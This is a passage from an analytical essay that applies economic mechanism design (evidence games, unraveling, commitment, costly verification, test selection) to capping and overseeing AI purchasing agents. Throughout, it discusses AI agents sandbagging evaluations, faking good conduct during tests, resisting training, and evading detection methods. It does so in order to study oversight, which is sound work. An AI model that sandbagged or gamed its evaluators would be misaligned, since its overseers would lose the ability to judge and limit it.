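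$$\min\{c,\;1-b(c)\},$$

which is the ideal cap for that bias, or the agent's own limit if that is lower.

The chain cannot observe $c$, so it has to rely on the evaluation. Every agent prefers a higher cap, as long as it can use it, and every agent can score lower than its capability warrants. If a lower score earned a higher cap, more capable agents would aim for that score, so the cap must never fall as the score rises. The value of the evaluation depends on whether the ideal caps already have this property, as the paper's two examples show for capabilities between 0.5 and 1.

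| Capability $c$ | Bias if $b=0.5-0.4c$ | Ideal cap | Bias if $b=0.4c-0.1$ | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

When bias falls with capability, the ideal cap rises across the whole range of capability. An agent gains nothing by sandbagging, because a lower score brings a lower cap. An agent with a capability of 0.9 would like the cap of 0.90 that the most capable agents get, but it cannot pass their test. A test of ability also reveals bias, and the agents that the chain most wants to restrain cannot fake a pass. The chain can therefore use the ideal caps and do as well as if it knew everything about its agent.

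When bias rises with capability, the most capable agent should have a cap of 0.70. But it can deliberately fail the hardest questions, appear to have a capability of 0.8, and get a cap of 0.78. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the chain's best option is then to set one cap for all agents, so the evaluation adds nothing. If all capabilities in the range are equally likely, their formula puts that cap at about 0.749, or 749 units. Agents that can't place orders that large are limited by their own ability.

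The loss in this example is small. Compared with ideal caps, the common cap costs the chain about $67 a week with the most capable agent and about $9 a week on average, on the same scale of $1,000 for a loss of 0.01. The ideal caps for the agents it affects are fairly close together, so one cap suits them all reasonably well. The loss from an uninformative evaluation would be larger if capable agents were much more biased than others, or if their errors were more expensive.

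Bias could also be worst in the middle of the capability range. In the paper's example, it is 0.08 at either end and 0.48 at the midpoint. The chain then sets one cap for a broad middle group and raises it for agents that pass the hardest tests, up to 0.92 for the most capable. Those agents have no reason to sandbag, and the biased agents in the middle cannot pass those tests.

All three results depend on knowing $b(c)$, which no developer can look up. Bergemann and colleagues analyse the possibility that more capable systems converge on human values, but offer no evidence for it. They also assume that each capability comes with exactly one bias. If equally capable agents could be either neutral or biased, the chain could not tell from a perfect score which kind it had.

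### Catching an agent that underperforms

If the chain could stop agents from sandbagging, it could use the ideal caps even when bias rises with capability. Stopping sandbagging means shrinking $M(c)$ until it contains only $c$. One approach borrows from neuropsychologists who test patients for feigned memory loss. A patient who does not know the answers to multiple-choice questions will score near chance, so one who scores far below chance must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and it gives 10 or fewer less than once in a thousand attempts.

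*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models prompted to underperform. The method missed the underperformance because the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly across positions, a model that always picks the first option scores near chance, just like one that lacks the knowledge to answer. More capable models might avoid correct answers more systematically, but they might also keep their scores near chance to escape detection.

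Another approach is to compare the same agent's performance under different incentives. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because evaluators may not know what a model is capable of. Its experiment gives a model data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that it has already answered ten correctly and that models with more than ten correct answers have their capacity for sabotage removed. Lower accuracy with the note suggests sandbagging. The comparison depends on the model doing its best without the note, because a model that sandbags in both conditions shows no drop.

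Evaluators can also try to force out a hidden ability by training the model further or adding a little random noise to it. Researchers develop such methods on password-locked models, which they train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes substantial progress in recovering abilities hidden this way. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that noise could rule out some kinds of sandbagging, but they cite evidence that concealment tends to survive countermeasures. Some models even resist the further training, by never trying the behaviour it would reward.

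### Every type can behave well

Tests of conduct lack the asymmetry that tests of ability have, because to pass one an agent needs only to know what the principal regards as good conduct and be able to do it. In a simulated month of purchasing, an overstocker can order exactly what the shops will sell, and a neutral agent could order too much. Each type can therefore produce any record that the other can, and the evidence structure is

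$$M(\text{neutral})=M(\text{overstocker})=\{\text{neutral},\ \text{overstocker}\}.$$

This is cheap talk again, even though the agent has acted. It satisfies the nested range condition, so truthful mechanisms suffice, but the best of them is the single cap of 717 units. Making the simulation longer or harder does not change the sets. If anything, a more capable agent makes matters worse, because it is better able to work out what its evaluators want to see.

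With real orders, unlike simulated ones, an overstocker that orders correctly during a probationary period gives up the full shelves it prefers. If the period is long enough, it may decide that a higher cap later is not worth the wait. But this works by making the agent sacrifice something in order to lie, and how much it must sacrifice depends on how patient it is, another part of its type that the chain does not know.

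A capability test can replace a preference test when capability and preferences are related in a known and favourable way, as in the example where bias falls with capability. Otherwise, the chain needs evidence, other than orders, that a neutral agent can produce and an overstocker cannot. The overstocker's set would then contain only itself, and the chain could set a cap of 1,000 units for agents that proved they were neutral and 600 for all others.

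## Deciding whether to wait for disclosure or commit to a rule

Giving 600 units to every agent without proof is right only if every neutral agent has proof. If some have none, the chain has to decide what to conclude from an agent's silence. It could wait, look at whatever evidence agents choose to show, and then set the limit that seems best. Or it could make a *commitment* by fixing its response to each piece of evidence, and to silence, before seeing any. Commitment usually helps in mechanism design because a principal can promise things it would not choose to do afterwards. But with *hard evidence*, which an agent can withhold but not forge, commitment often adds nothing.

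### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose an outside examiner gives each agent a certificate of its forecasting accuracy. The chain wants to match each agent's limit to its accuracy, and the appropriate limits are 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 units, each equally common among the agents. Every agent wants the highest limit it can get. An agent can show its certificate or withhold it, and the chain knows that every agent has one.

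If no agent showed its certificate, the chain would give them all the average, 600 units. An agent suited to 1,000 would do better by showing its certificate. Once the chain expects those agents to do so, the silent ones average only 500 units, so agents suited to 800 show theirs too. The average among silent agents then falls to 400, so agents suited to 600 show their certificates, and then to 300, so those suited to 400 do the same. Only agents suited to 200 units remain, and they get 200 whether or not they show their certificates.

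Economists call this *unraveling*. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Lipman (2023) explains in *Hotelling Lectures* that the only equilibrium outcome is the one that would occur if the principal had known every agent's type from the start. The principal doesn't need a test or a rule that forces agents to disclose.

### What full disclosure requires

In 1990, Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura worked out when informed parties will reveal everything. Roughly, each party must be able to prove that it is no worse than it really is, each must gain whenever the principal thinks better of it, and the principal must assume the worst that the evidence allows. The proof can be one-sided, like the archaeologist's coin. In Lipman's illustration, people can prove that they have at least a certain sum by showing it. If everyone wants to look rich, this kind of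 proof is enough, because each person will show all their money.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) credits the 1990 paper with showing that full revelation requires agents to be able to prove what they know. Agents may lack the time to prove everything. Lipman describes a seller whose product has several features, each good or bad, and who has time to demonstrate only one. If the seller demonstrates a good feature chosen at random, the buyer learns only that the product has at least one good feature. If the seller always demonstrates the first good feature on a list, a buyer who sees the fourth knows that the first three are bad. Cost can also prevent disclosure, since agents that would gain little from showing a certificate will not pay to do so.

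Agents may also gain nothing by improving the chain's opinion of them. Suppose the chain can only deploy or reject an agent, and wants to deploy those suited to at least 500 units. The average agent is suited to 600, so if all agents stay silent, the chain deploys them all. The best agents then have no reason to show their certificates, because the chain deploys them anyway. In another equilibrium, the chain rejects any agent that does not prove it is suited to at least 500 units. The chain could guarantee this better outcome by announcing that policy in advance.

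Some agents would even lose if their preferences became fully known. A buyer who learns the lowest price a supplier would accept has no reason to pay more. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies such cases and shows that an agent can be worse off in some equilibria than if it had no evidence to disclose.

### Agents that may have nothing to show

In 1985 Dye studied the case in which the informed party may have no evidence. Let $v$ be the limit that suits an agent, in thousands of units, and suppose that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose also that only half of all agents have a certificate, and that the chain cannot tell an agent without one from an agent that is hiding a bad one. The chain gives silent agents a limit of $v^*$, the average of what suits them. An agent with a certificate shows it only if its own $v$ is higher, so

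$$v^*=\mathbb{E}\big[v \mid \text{no certificate, or } v\le v^*\big].$$

The agents without a certificate make up half of the total and average 0.5. Those hiding a certificate make up a share $v^*/2$ of the total and average $v^*/2$. Therefore

$$v^*=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac{v^*}{2}\cdot\tfrac{v^*}{2}}{\tfrac12+\tfrac{v^*}{2}},$$

which simplifies to $v^{*2}+2v^*-1=0$ and gives $v^*=\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$. Agents suited to less than 414 units stay silent, along with all those that have no certificate. Together they make up about 71% of agents. Unraveling stops there because silence now has an innocent explanation.

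Making certificates more common helps only slowly. If a share $q$ of agents has one, the cutoff is $\sqrt{1-q}\,/\,(1+\sqrt{1-q})$, which is 0.24 when 90% of agents have certificates and still 0.09 when 99% do.

The same reasoning gives the right cap for agents that do not prove they are neutral. Suppose that only half of the neutral agents can prove they are neutral. Two thirds of the agents that offer no proof are then overstockers. The formula for a cap under unknown bias gives 673 units, which is between the common cap of 717 and the cap of 600 for a known overstocker.

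Being able to stay silent can also change what an agent does beforehand. In another of Lipman's examples, a manager who cares only about today's share price chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a gamble worth 6 or 0 with equal odds. If investors expect the safe project, the price without news is 4. A manager who secretly gambles can announce a 6 and hide a 0, so the price will be either 6 or 4. Investors therefore cannot keep expecting the safe project, even though it is worth more on average. Lipman, Ben-Porath and Dekel proved that this kind of incentive can destroy up to half of the value the manager could have produced. A purchasing agent that could hide its failed trials would have a similar reason to take risks in its trials.

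### People who are too trusting of silence

Unraveling also depends on the principal drawing the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested whether people do this. Their 324 subjects played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, a computer showed one member of the pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more the closer the guess was, while the sender earned more the higher the guess was. If unraveling were complete, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 after silence.

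Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11.0% of the 1s. In sessions without feedback, receivers' average guess after silence was between 2.2 and 2.3, so a sender with a 2 gained by hiding it. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3. Some subjects who hid low numbers to their advantage as senders still misjudged silence as receivers.

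In sessions where Jin and colleagues told subjects the secret number after every round, the average guess after silence fell to 1.90, and play eventually reached the predicted outcome. Showing other subjects the totals from all the earlier rounds did not have this effect. A firm rarely finds out what a silent agent was hiding, so it is more like the subjects who got no feedback.

An agent with plenty of evidence can show only the best of it instead of staying silent. Farina and colleagues let senders show at most one piece of evidence in some cases and at most three in others. The number of pieces they could choose from ranged from that limit to 50. Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more to choose from, but not sceptical enough. Their errors were about as large in response to selected evidence as to silence, but selection distorted their guesses more overall because it was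 much more common. Requiring an agent to show three trial results would do little good if it could choose them from 50, because it would have shown its best three anyway.

Agents that expect scepticism may reveal more than they need to. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more bad news, because they expected receivers to distrust a partial disclosure. But receivers were no more sceptical with two attributes than with one.

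A chain can avoid such errors by calculating the right limit for silent agents once and writing it into its purchasing software. It might do even better by committing to a different limit that would make agents reveal more.

### When commitment adds nothing

In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) prove that in a broad class of cases no other rule would do better. In their model, an agent can show all or part of its evidence and always wants a higher reward, while the principal wants the reward to fit the agent's type. One example is a dean who sets a professor's salary. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60, a quarter have good news and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Without commitment, the dean pays 90 to those who show good news. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean pays every silent professor 50, the average for that group.

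The dean would like to pay professors with bad news, who are worth 30, less than those with no news, who are worth 60. But a professor with bad news can stay silent, and will reveal it only if doing so earns at least as much as silence. The dean therefore has to pay the first group at least as much as the second. Paying them more would move the salaries further from what each group is worth, so the dean does best by paying both groups the same. The best rule the dean could announce in advance is then to pay 90 for good news and 50 otherwise, which is what happens without any announcement.

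A short calculation gives the same result for Dye's case. If the chain commits to a limit $x$ for silent agents and gives the others what their certificates justify, its average squared error is

$$L(x)=\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac1{12}+\big(x-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big]+\tfrac{x^3}{6}.$$

The bracket covers agents without certificates, and the last term covers those that hide one. The error is smallest where $x^2+2x-1=0$, the same equation that gave 0.414 earlier. Threatening silent agents with a limit of 200 units would lead more agents to show certificates, but because so many silent agents have none, it would raise the error from 0.057 to 0.088, which is worse than the 0.083 with no certificates. Promising to ignore silence, and so giving silent agents 500 units, would raise the error to 0.0625. Hart and colleagues argue similarly that a court in a criminal trial should not commit itself to ignoring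 a defendant's silence if the aim is to fit the judgment to the facts.

Their proof requires every type to want the same thing and every agent to be able to show all its evidence. The types that each type can pass for must satisfy the nested range condition. The principal's expected payoff must also rise to a single peak and then fall as the reward increases, whatever the principal believes about the agent. The chain's caps meet these requirements up to 1,000 units, since every agent wants a higher cap and the chain's average loss falls and then rises as the cap increases.

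The theorem also covers only some of the possible equilibria. Suppose 20% of professors have only good news and are worth 102, and another 5% have both good and bad news and are worth 42. In one equilibrium, nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. Nobody gains by showing good news, because the dean would assume that anyone who did was probably hiding bad news.

Hart and colleagues exclude such cases by considering only *truth-leaning* equilibria. In these, an agent that would get the same reward either way reveals the whole truth, and a principal that sees evidence it did not expect anyone to show takes it at face value. The dean would then pay 102 for good news, so professors who had it would no longer stay silent. All truth-leaning equilibria give the same rewards as the best rule under commitment. A principal that doubts whether its agents will lean towards the truth can still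 use commitment to avoid a worse equilibrium.

A truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist if the principal has only a few options. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) gives the example of a regulator that approves or rejects aircraft designs, half of which are bad. The maker has evidence of the fault in two thirds of the bad designs, and the regulator approves a design only if it is at least two thirds likely to be good. If the maker disclosed all its evidence of faults, a design without any would be 75% likely to be good and the regulator would approve it, so the maker would start hiding evidence. In every equilibrium, the maker hides enough evidence that the regulator rejects every design. But since the regulator rejects the design either way, a truth-leaning maker would disclose all its evidence. The regulator would then approve designs without evidence of a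 fault, so none of these equilibria is truth-leaning.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to several agents. Suppose the chain has one job to give and wants the most accurate agent. It works out Dye's cutoff for each agent, which is the accuracy it would expect if that agent stayed silent. The agent with the highest cutoff is favoured and gets the job unless another agent proves an accuracy above that cutoff. In that case, the job goes to whichever agent proves the highest accuracy. If one agent has a certificate half the time and another has one 90% of the time, their cutoffs are 0.41 and 0.24. The first agent is favoured because its silence is weaker evidence against it.

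Under this rule, an agent's best choice does not depend on what the other agents do. Ben-Porath and colleagues also prove that the principal gains nothing by randomising. They allow some of an agent's types to want the job and others to want to avoid it, but any two types of the same agent must rank the outcomes in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.

### An experiment in which commitment helped

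Commitment changed outcomes in a laboratory experiment, even in a game where the theorem implies that it should not. Osun and Ozbay (2025), in another paper titled *Evidence Games*, compared a simple evidence game with and without commitment. When the people who set the rewards could commit to them in advance, they matched rewards to performance more accurately, and the people with the evidence earned more overall. Osun and Ozbay attribute the difference to lying aversion, which leads some people to reveal bad evidence even though hiding it would pay better.

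The dean's problem shows how such an aversion can make commitment useful. Suppose that professors with bad news dislike hiding it as much as losing 10 in salary. Without commitment, the dean would pay 30 for bad news and 50 for silence, and these professors would still hide their news. If the dean instead committed to paying about 43 for bad news and 53 for silence, they would be just willing to reveal it, and the dean's average squared error would fall from 150 to about 67. The dean has to commit to these salaries in advance because, after seeing the bad news, the dean would prefer to pay 30.

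Farina and colleagues found a similar aversion in a minority of senders, who held back their most favourable evidence when it would have misled the receiver. An AI agent might have learned a similar reluctance in training, but a principal should look for evidence of it before designing a rule that depends on it.

### Agents that care which task they get

Commitment can also help a principal whose payoff does not have a single peak. In an example from Lipman, there are 1,000 types, all of which want the principal to choose as high a number as possible. Every type can prove its number except type 1,000, which is twice as common as any other. Suppose the principal gains only by choosing the agent's exact number. If it waits, its best response to silence is 1,000, so nobody shows proof and it is right 2 times in 1,001. If it commits to answering silence with zero, all the other types show proof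 and it is right 999 times in 1,001. Commitment would not help a principal that wanted to minimise its squared error. Its best answer to silence is about 62 either way, because zero would be much too low for type 1,000.

An agent with different preferences can have the same effect. Hart and colleagues change the dean's problem so that half the professors are worth 60 and have no evidence, while the other half are worth 30 and can prove it. Those worth 30 want a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. Without commitment, they hide their evidence and the dean pays everyone 45. With commitment, the dean can offer 30 to professors who reveal that they are worth 30, and 70 to those who stay silent. Both salaries are equally far from 50, so professors worth 30 are willing to reveal their evidence. The dean's average squared error falls from 225 to 50. But the dean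 must keep paying 70 to the silent professors, who are worth 60, because if silence paid 60 the others would hide their evidence again.

*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a more general test. If an agent has finitely many strategies and a slight change to the best rule can change the principal's payoff only slightly, the principal gains nothing by committing. The dean's rule fails this test because paying silent professors 69 instead of 70 would make those with bad news hide it.

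Hancart also shows that commitment can help even when all types rank the outcomes alike. Suppose the chain can set a low, medium or high limit, and agents with bad evidence value these at 0, 0.7 and 1. The chain could give a medium limit to agents that reveal bad evidence, and give silent agents a 70% chance of a high limit and a 30% chance of a low one. Agents with bad evidence would be willing to reveal it, since revealing it and staying silent are both worth 0.7 to them. With the payoffs in Hancart's example, and 40% of agents having no evidence, this raises the principal's payoff from 1.54 to 1.58.

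Wang and colleagues found that an AI agent may care which task it gets, not only how much authority comes with it. This causes no difficulty if there are only two tasks to assign. Lipman shows that commitment has no value when the principal has just two options, even if some types of agent want one and some the other. With three tasks, commitment can have value. Suppose half of the chain's agents are flawed and hold a test report that proves it, while the sound agents have no evidence to show. Flawed agents like drafting orders best, then sorting supplier lists, then checking invoices.

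| Task | Value to the chain if the agent is sound | Value to the chain if the agent is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting orders | 10 | 0 |
| Checking invoices | 8 | 0 |
| Sorting supplier lists | 2 | 6 |

If the chain waits for disclosure, it will assign list sorting to any agent that proves it is flawed. Flawed agents therefore stay silent, and the chain has every agent draft orders, for an average value of 5. If the chain instead commits to having silent agents check invoices, flawed agents show their reports because they would rather sort lists, and the average value rises to 7. The chain would then know that its silent agents were sound and would be tempted to have them draft orders instead. If flawed agents expected this, they would hide their reports again.

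## Choosing which tests to run

A principal that does not want to depend on what agents choose to disclose can check the agents itself. The hardware chain could pay specialists to examine its purchasing agent thoroughly, which is expensive, or run a quick, cheaper test that is sometimes wrong. The chain therefore has to decide which claims to check, how often, and with which test.

### Checking only the claims worth faking

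Economists began with inspections that are costly but always right. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, studied people whose income others can see only by paying to verify it. Suppose a borrower owes 100. Borrowers whose reports go unchecked must all repay the same amount, because otherwise they would all make the unchecked report with the lowest repayment. The lender therefore leaves those who repay the full 100 unchecked, verifies those who claim to have less, and takes what they have. In one-period models of this kind, the reports worth verifying are always the low ones, and Chang (1990), in *The Dynamic Structure of Optimal Debt Contracts*, extended that result to loans over two periods.

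The chain likewise needs to check only claims of neutrality, and it need not check all of them if a liar has something to lose. Suppose that a successful lie gains $G$, that an inspection detects a lie with probability $d$, and that a detected liar forfeits the gain and also suffers a penalty $P$. If the chain inspects a share $q$ of claims, lying does not pay when

$$(1-qd)\,G \le qd\,P, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q \ge \frac{G}{d\,(G+P)}.$$

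If an agent gains 1 from a lie, the largest penalty is 4 and inspections detect 80% of lies, inspecting a quarter of claims is enough to make lying unprofitable. With perfect detection, inspecting a fifth would be enough. With no penalty, the agent loses nothing by trying a lie that fails, so the chain would have to inspect every claim and detect every lie.

In the ordering model, an overstocker that passes for neutral gets a cap of 1,000 units instead of 600, which is worth 0.149 a week by its own measure. Its potential loss depends on how the chain responds that week to a failed inspection. The table applies the formula to three possible responses.

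| Response to a failed inspection | Claims to inspect if detection is perfect | Claims to inspect if detection is 80% | Weekly cost of a 10% false positive rate, with 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 600 units | 100% | no share is enough | – |
| Chain orders a fixed 500 units itself | 67% | 84% | $350 |
| No order that week | 17% | 21% | $360 |

Knowing the agent's bias was worth about $620 a week, averaged over both types. If the chain had to inspect every claim of neutrality, which half of its agents make, it could afford about $1,200 for each perfect inspection. If it can block a liar's orders, it needs to inspect only 17% of those claims and could afford about $7,000 for each.

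The chain also has to commit to inspecting. Once the threat of inspection keeps agents honest, inspections find nothing, and the chain will be tempted to stop paying for them. If agents expect it to stop, they will have a reason to lie again.

### What false positives cost honest agents

The last column of the table shows why errors matter even when nobody lies. Suppose an inspection wrongly flags an honest agent with probability $f$, and that an honest agent values its claim as much as a liar would. At the lowest inspection rate that deters lying, its expected loss is

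$$q f\,(G+P) = \frac{f}{d}\,G.$$

The size of the penalty doesn't change how much honest agents lose on average, because a larger penalty lets the chain inspect less often but makes each mistake proportionally more harmful. With 80% detection and a 10% false positive rate, honest agents lose an average of one eighth of the value of their claims. If the penalty is 4 times the value of a claim, 2.5% of them lose 5 times that value. If it is 99 times, about one in 800 loses 100 times that value.

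When a neutral agent is wrongly flagged, the chain gets a week of badly chosen orders or no orders at all. Either response costs about $350 a week on average, excluding inspection costs. That is more than half of what knowing the bias is worth. If the false positive rate rose above about 30%, neutral agents would do better to call themselves overstockers and accept the cap of 600.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, look for rules that treat honest agents better. In their example, students report their own scores on a home exam, from 0 to 1, and a teacher can retest some of them in class. If retests are accurate, the teacher offers every student a minimum grade $\gamma$ without checking, and retests a student who claims a higher score $t$ with probability $(t-\gamma)/(t+\xi)$, where $-\xi$ is the lowest grade the teacher may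 give a liar. The teacher retests higher claims more often, so a student who falsely claims any score above $\gamma$ has an expected grade of exactly $\gamma$. No other rule that keeps students honest and never punishes honest students has both fewer retests and more accurate grades. With the actual distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, retesting 20% of students keeps average grade inflation below 5%, even if a liar's grade cannot go below zero.

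When retests are noisy, this rule punishes honest students who have a bad day. Meir and colleagues therefore make the grade change gradually with the retest score $s$ instead of punishing every shortfall. In their simplest version, the teacher retests a student who claims $\hat t$ with probability $\hat t$. The grade is $\hat t+\tfrac14$ without a retest and $2s-\tfrac34$ with one. A student whose true average is $t$ then expects

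$$\tfrac14+2t\,\hat t-\hat t^{\,2},$$

which is highest at $\hat t=t$. The teacher does not need to know how noisy the retest is, only that it is right on average. But if true scores are spread evenly, the teacher has to retest half of the class and grades come out 1/12 too high on average.

### Choosing one agent from several

Inspections can also help a principal choose between agents. Suppose the chain has one week-long job to assign and two agents that both want it. Each agent knows its own value to the chain, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The chain can check an agent's value for $80. If it chooses at random without checking, it gets $500 on average. If it always checks the agent that claims the higher value, and gives that agent the job if the claim is true, it gets an average of $587 after paying for the check.

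Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, prove that the chain should instead favour one of the agents. The favoured agent gets the job without a check unless the other claims more than $400. Above that, the chain checks whichever agent claims more and gives that agent the job if its claim is true. This raises the average to $608. Neither agent gains by lying, because the favoured agent's claim makes no difference when the other's is low, and otherwise the winner is always checked. Every optimal rule either has this form or chooses at random between rules that do. The threshold depends on the cost of checking the favoured agent. If both agents cost the same amount $c$ to check, and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is $t^*=\sqrt{2c}$ for $c$ up to a half.

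If the costs differ, the principal should favour the agent with the highest $t^*-c$, which rises with the checking cost $c$. The principal checks the favoured agent least often, so it makes sense to favour one that is expensive to check. If checking one agent costs $80 and checking the other costs $20, the chain should favour the first. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that agents then have a reason to make themselves harder to check. A chain that used this rule to choose between developers' models would reward developers for making their models opaque.

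The chain may learn an agent's value only from its work, when it can no longer take back the whole job. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this case. Suppose the chain can take away three quarters of the benefit from an agent that lied. A poor agent that claims to be excellent then has the same chance of selection as an excellent agent, and keeps a quarter of the benefit if selected. To keep poor agents honest, the chain has to give them at least a quarter of an excellent agent's chance of selection.

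That requirement limits how much the chain can gain from competition. If values are spread evenly up to $1,000, the formulas of Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk imply that the chain cannot average more than $667, no matter how many agents apply. It can reach that figure with three applicants. The chain shortlists every agent that claims at least $667 and gives each of the others about a 7% chance of being shortlisted. It then picks one at random from the shortlist, or from all three if the shortlist is empty. If the chain could see the agents' values, the best of three applicants would be worth $750 on average, and the best of ten would be worth $909.

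### A cheap signal before an expensive inspection

A principal may have a noisy signal already available and also be able to carry out an accurate inspection that takes a lot of work. A developer with a probe already built and a team able to study the network for weeks is roughly in this position. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, work out how to combine the two when the principal must decide yes or no and every agent wants a yes. If the signal is favourable enough, the principal says yes without inspecting. Otherwise it says no unless the agent appeals, in which case it inspects the agent.

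In their example, half of all defendants are guilty, and the pretrial evidence points to the correct verdict two thirds of the time. For a range of trial costs, the judge should dismiss the case if the evidence suggests innocence and otherwise let the defendant choose between pleading guilty and standing trial. All of the innocent go free, and only a sixth of defendants stand trial. But a third of the guilty also go free, because the evidence suggested they were innocent.

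Kattwinkel and Knoepfle show that, under the best rule, the judge gains nothing by keeping the evidence secret. Secrecy can help under other rules. A guilty defendant who has not seen the evidence expects it to be unfavourable, so the judge can deter false pleas by holding trials only when it is. With the chances of acquittal held fixed at certain values, this halves the cost of trials in the example. But the judge can save as much while letting defendants see the evidence, by acquitting more of the guilty when the evidence favours them and fewer when it does not. By the same reasoning, a developer would lose nothing by telling an agent its probe score before the agent decides whether to appeal, provided that agents cannot use what they learn to change later scores.

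### When every lie carries some risk

The evidence structures of Green and Laffont make every lie either impossible or safe. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, show how little this kind of verification may achieve if it stops only large lies. If any mixture of two possible preferences is also possible, and agents can misstate their preferences only slightly, then the only rules that get truthful reports are those that would get them without verification. This is true however small the permitted lies are. A rule that gives agents no reason to tell small lies, whatever their preferences, also gives them no reason to tell large ones, so blocking large lies makes no difference. The same holds for elections in which a voter can misreport only by swapping two candidates who are next to each other in their ranking. Every voting rule that can elect any of three or more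 candidates and gives voters no reason to make such swaps is a dictatorship.

Caragiannis and colleagues therefore let an agent tell any lie, with some probability of being caught that may depend on both the truth and the claim. An agent caught lying loses its payment and may also have to pay a fine. If every lie has some chance of being caught, however small, a principal with enough money can get truthful reports under any decision rule. For example, if an agent gains 1 by lying and the chance of detection is 1%, a payment of 100 to every agent not caught lying is enough to deter the lie, but the principal has to pay all the honest agents too.

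### Matching the test to the claim

In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) give the principal a set of imperfect tests. The agent first states its type, and the principal uses that statement to choose a test. The agent sees the test and privately decides whether to try. The principal sees only whether the agent passed, and then makes its decision. If an agent of type $\theta$ tries, it passes test $\tau$ with a known probability $\pi(\tau\mid\theta)$. Any type can fail on purpose, as a sandbagging model does.

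Truthful mechanisms suffice in this setting because the principal chooses which test to run for each claim, much as in Strausz's repair of the revelation principle. The principal can also design the mechanism so that honest agents always try to pass their tests. If it would have wanted an agent to fail deliberately, it can let the agent try and treat a pass as a failure.

The chain must also choose which test to give an agent that claims to be neutral. Suppose neutral agents pass test A 90% of the time and overstockers pass it 30% of the time, while on test B the figures are 60% and 40%. The chain can replace B with A by counting a random two thirds of the passes on A as passes and everything else as failures. Neutral agents then pass 60% of the time, as on B, but overstockers pass only 20% of the time instead of 40%. The chain can therefore achieve with A whatever it could achieve by giving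 B to agents that claim to be neutral.

In general, Ball and Kattwinkel call test $\tau$ *more $\theta$-discerning* than test $\psi$ if there are probabilities $k_1\ge k_0$ such that

$$\pi(\tau\mid\theta)\,k_1+\big(1-\pi(\tau\mid\theta)\big)k_0=\pi(\psi\mid\theta),$$

$$\pi(\tau\mid\theta')\,k_1+\big(1-\pi(\tau\mid\theta')\big)k_0\le\pi(\psi\mid\theta')\quad\text{for every other type }\theta'.$$

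Here $k_1$ is the chance that the principal counts a pass on $\tau$ as a pass on $\psi$, and $k_0$ is the chance that it counts a failure on $\tau$ as a pass on $\psi$. The first line keeps the result fair to type $\theta$, and the second ensures that no other type benefits. Because $k_1 \ge k_0$, an agent cannot gain by failing deliberately.

Some pairs of tests have no such ranking. Suppose neutral agents always pass an easy test and overstockers pass it half the time, while neutral agents pass a hard test half the time and overstockers pass it 10% of the time. Neither test can imitate the other. The easy test never fails a neutral agent but passes more overstockers, so the better choice depends on how harmful each mistake is.

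If one test is at least as $\theta$-discerning as all the others, the principal can give it to every agent that claims to be $\theta$, whatever the principal is trying to achieve and whatever the agents want. When every type has such a test, the problem becomes much simpler. A single function

$$\alpha(\theta'\mid\theta)=\pi\big(\hat t(\theta')\mid\theta\big)$$

gives the chance that type $\theta$ passes the test $\hat t(\theta')$ assigned to type $\theta'$. The principal then only has to choose two decisions for each claim, one for a pass and one for a failure. This is the *reduced form* of the problem.

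Not every table of pass rates can serve as a reduced form. If honest agents always pass their own tests, the rates must satisfy

$$\alpha(\theta_3\mid\theta_1)\ge\alpha(\theta_3\mid\theta_2)\,\alpha(\theta_2\mid\theta_1).$$

Suppose a basic purchasing agent passes the competent exam half the time, and a competent agent passes the expert exam half the time. The chain can settle on one exam per grade without knowing what it wants to achieve only if a basic agent passes the expert exam at least a quarter of the time, which is the product of those two pass rates. If a basic agent passes it only 10% of the time, the expert exam may be a better way to check a claim of competence than the competent exam. When all pass rates are 0 or 1, this inequality is Green and Laffont's nested range condition.

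### What better tests are worth

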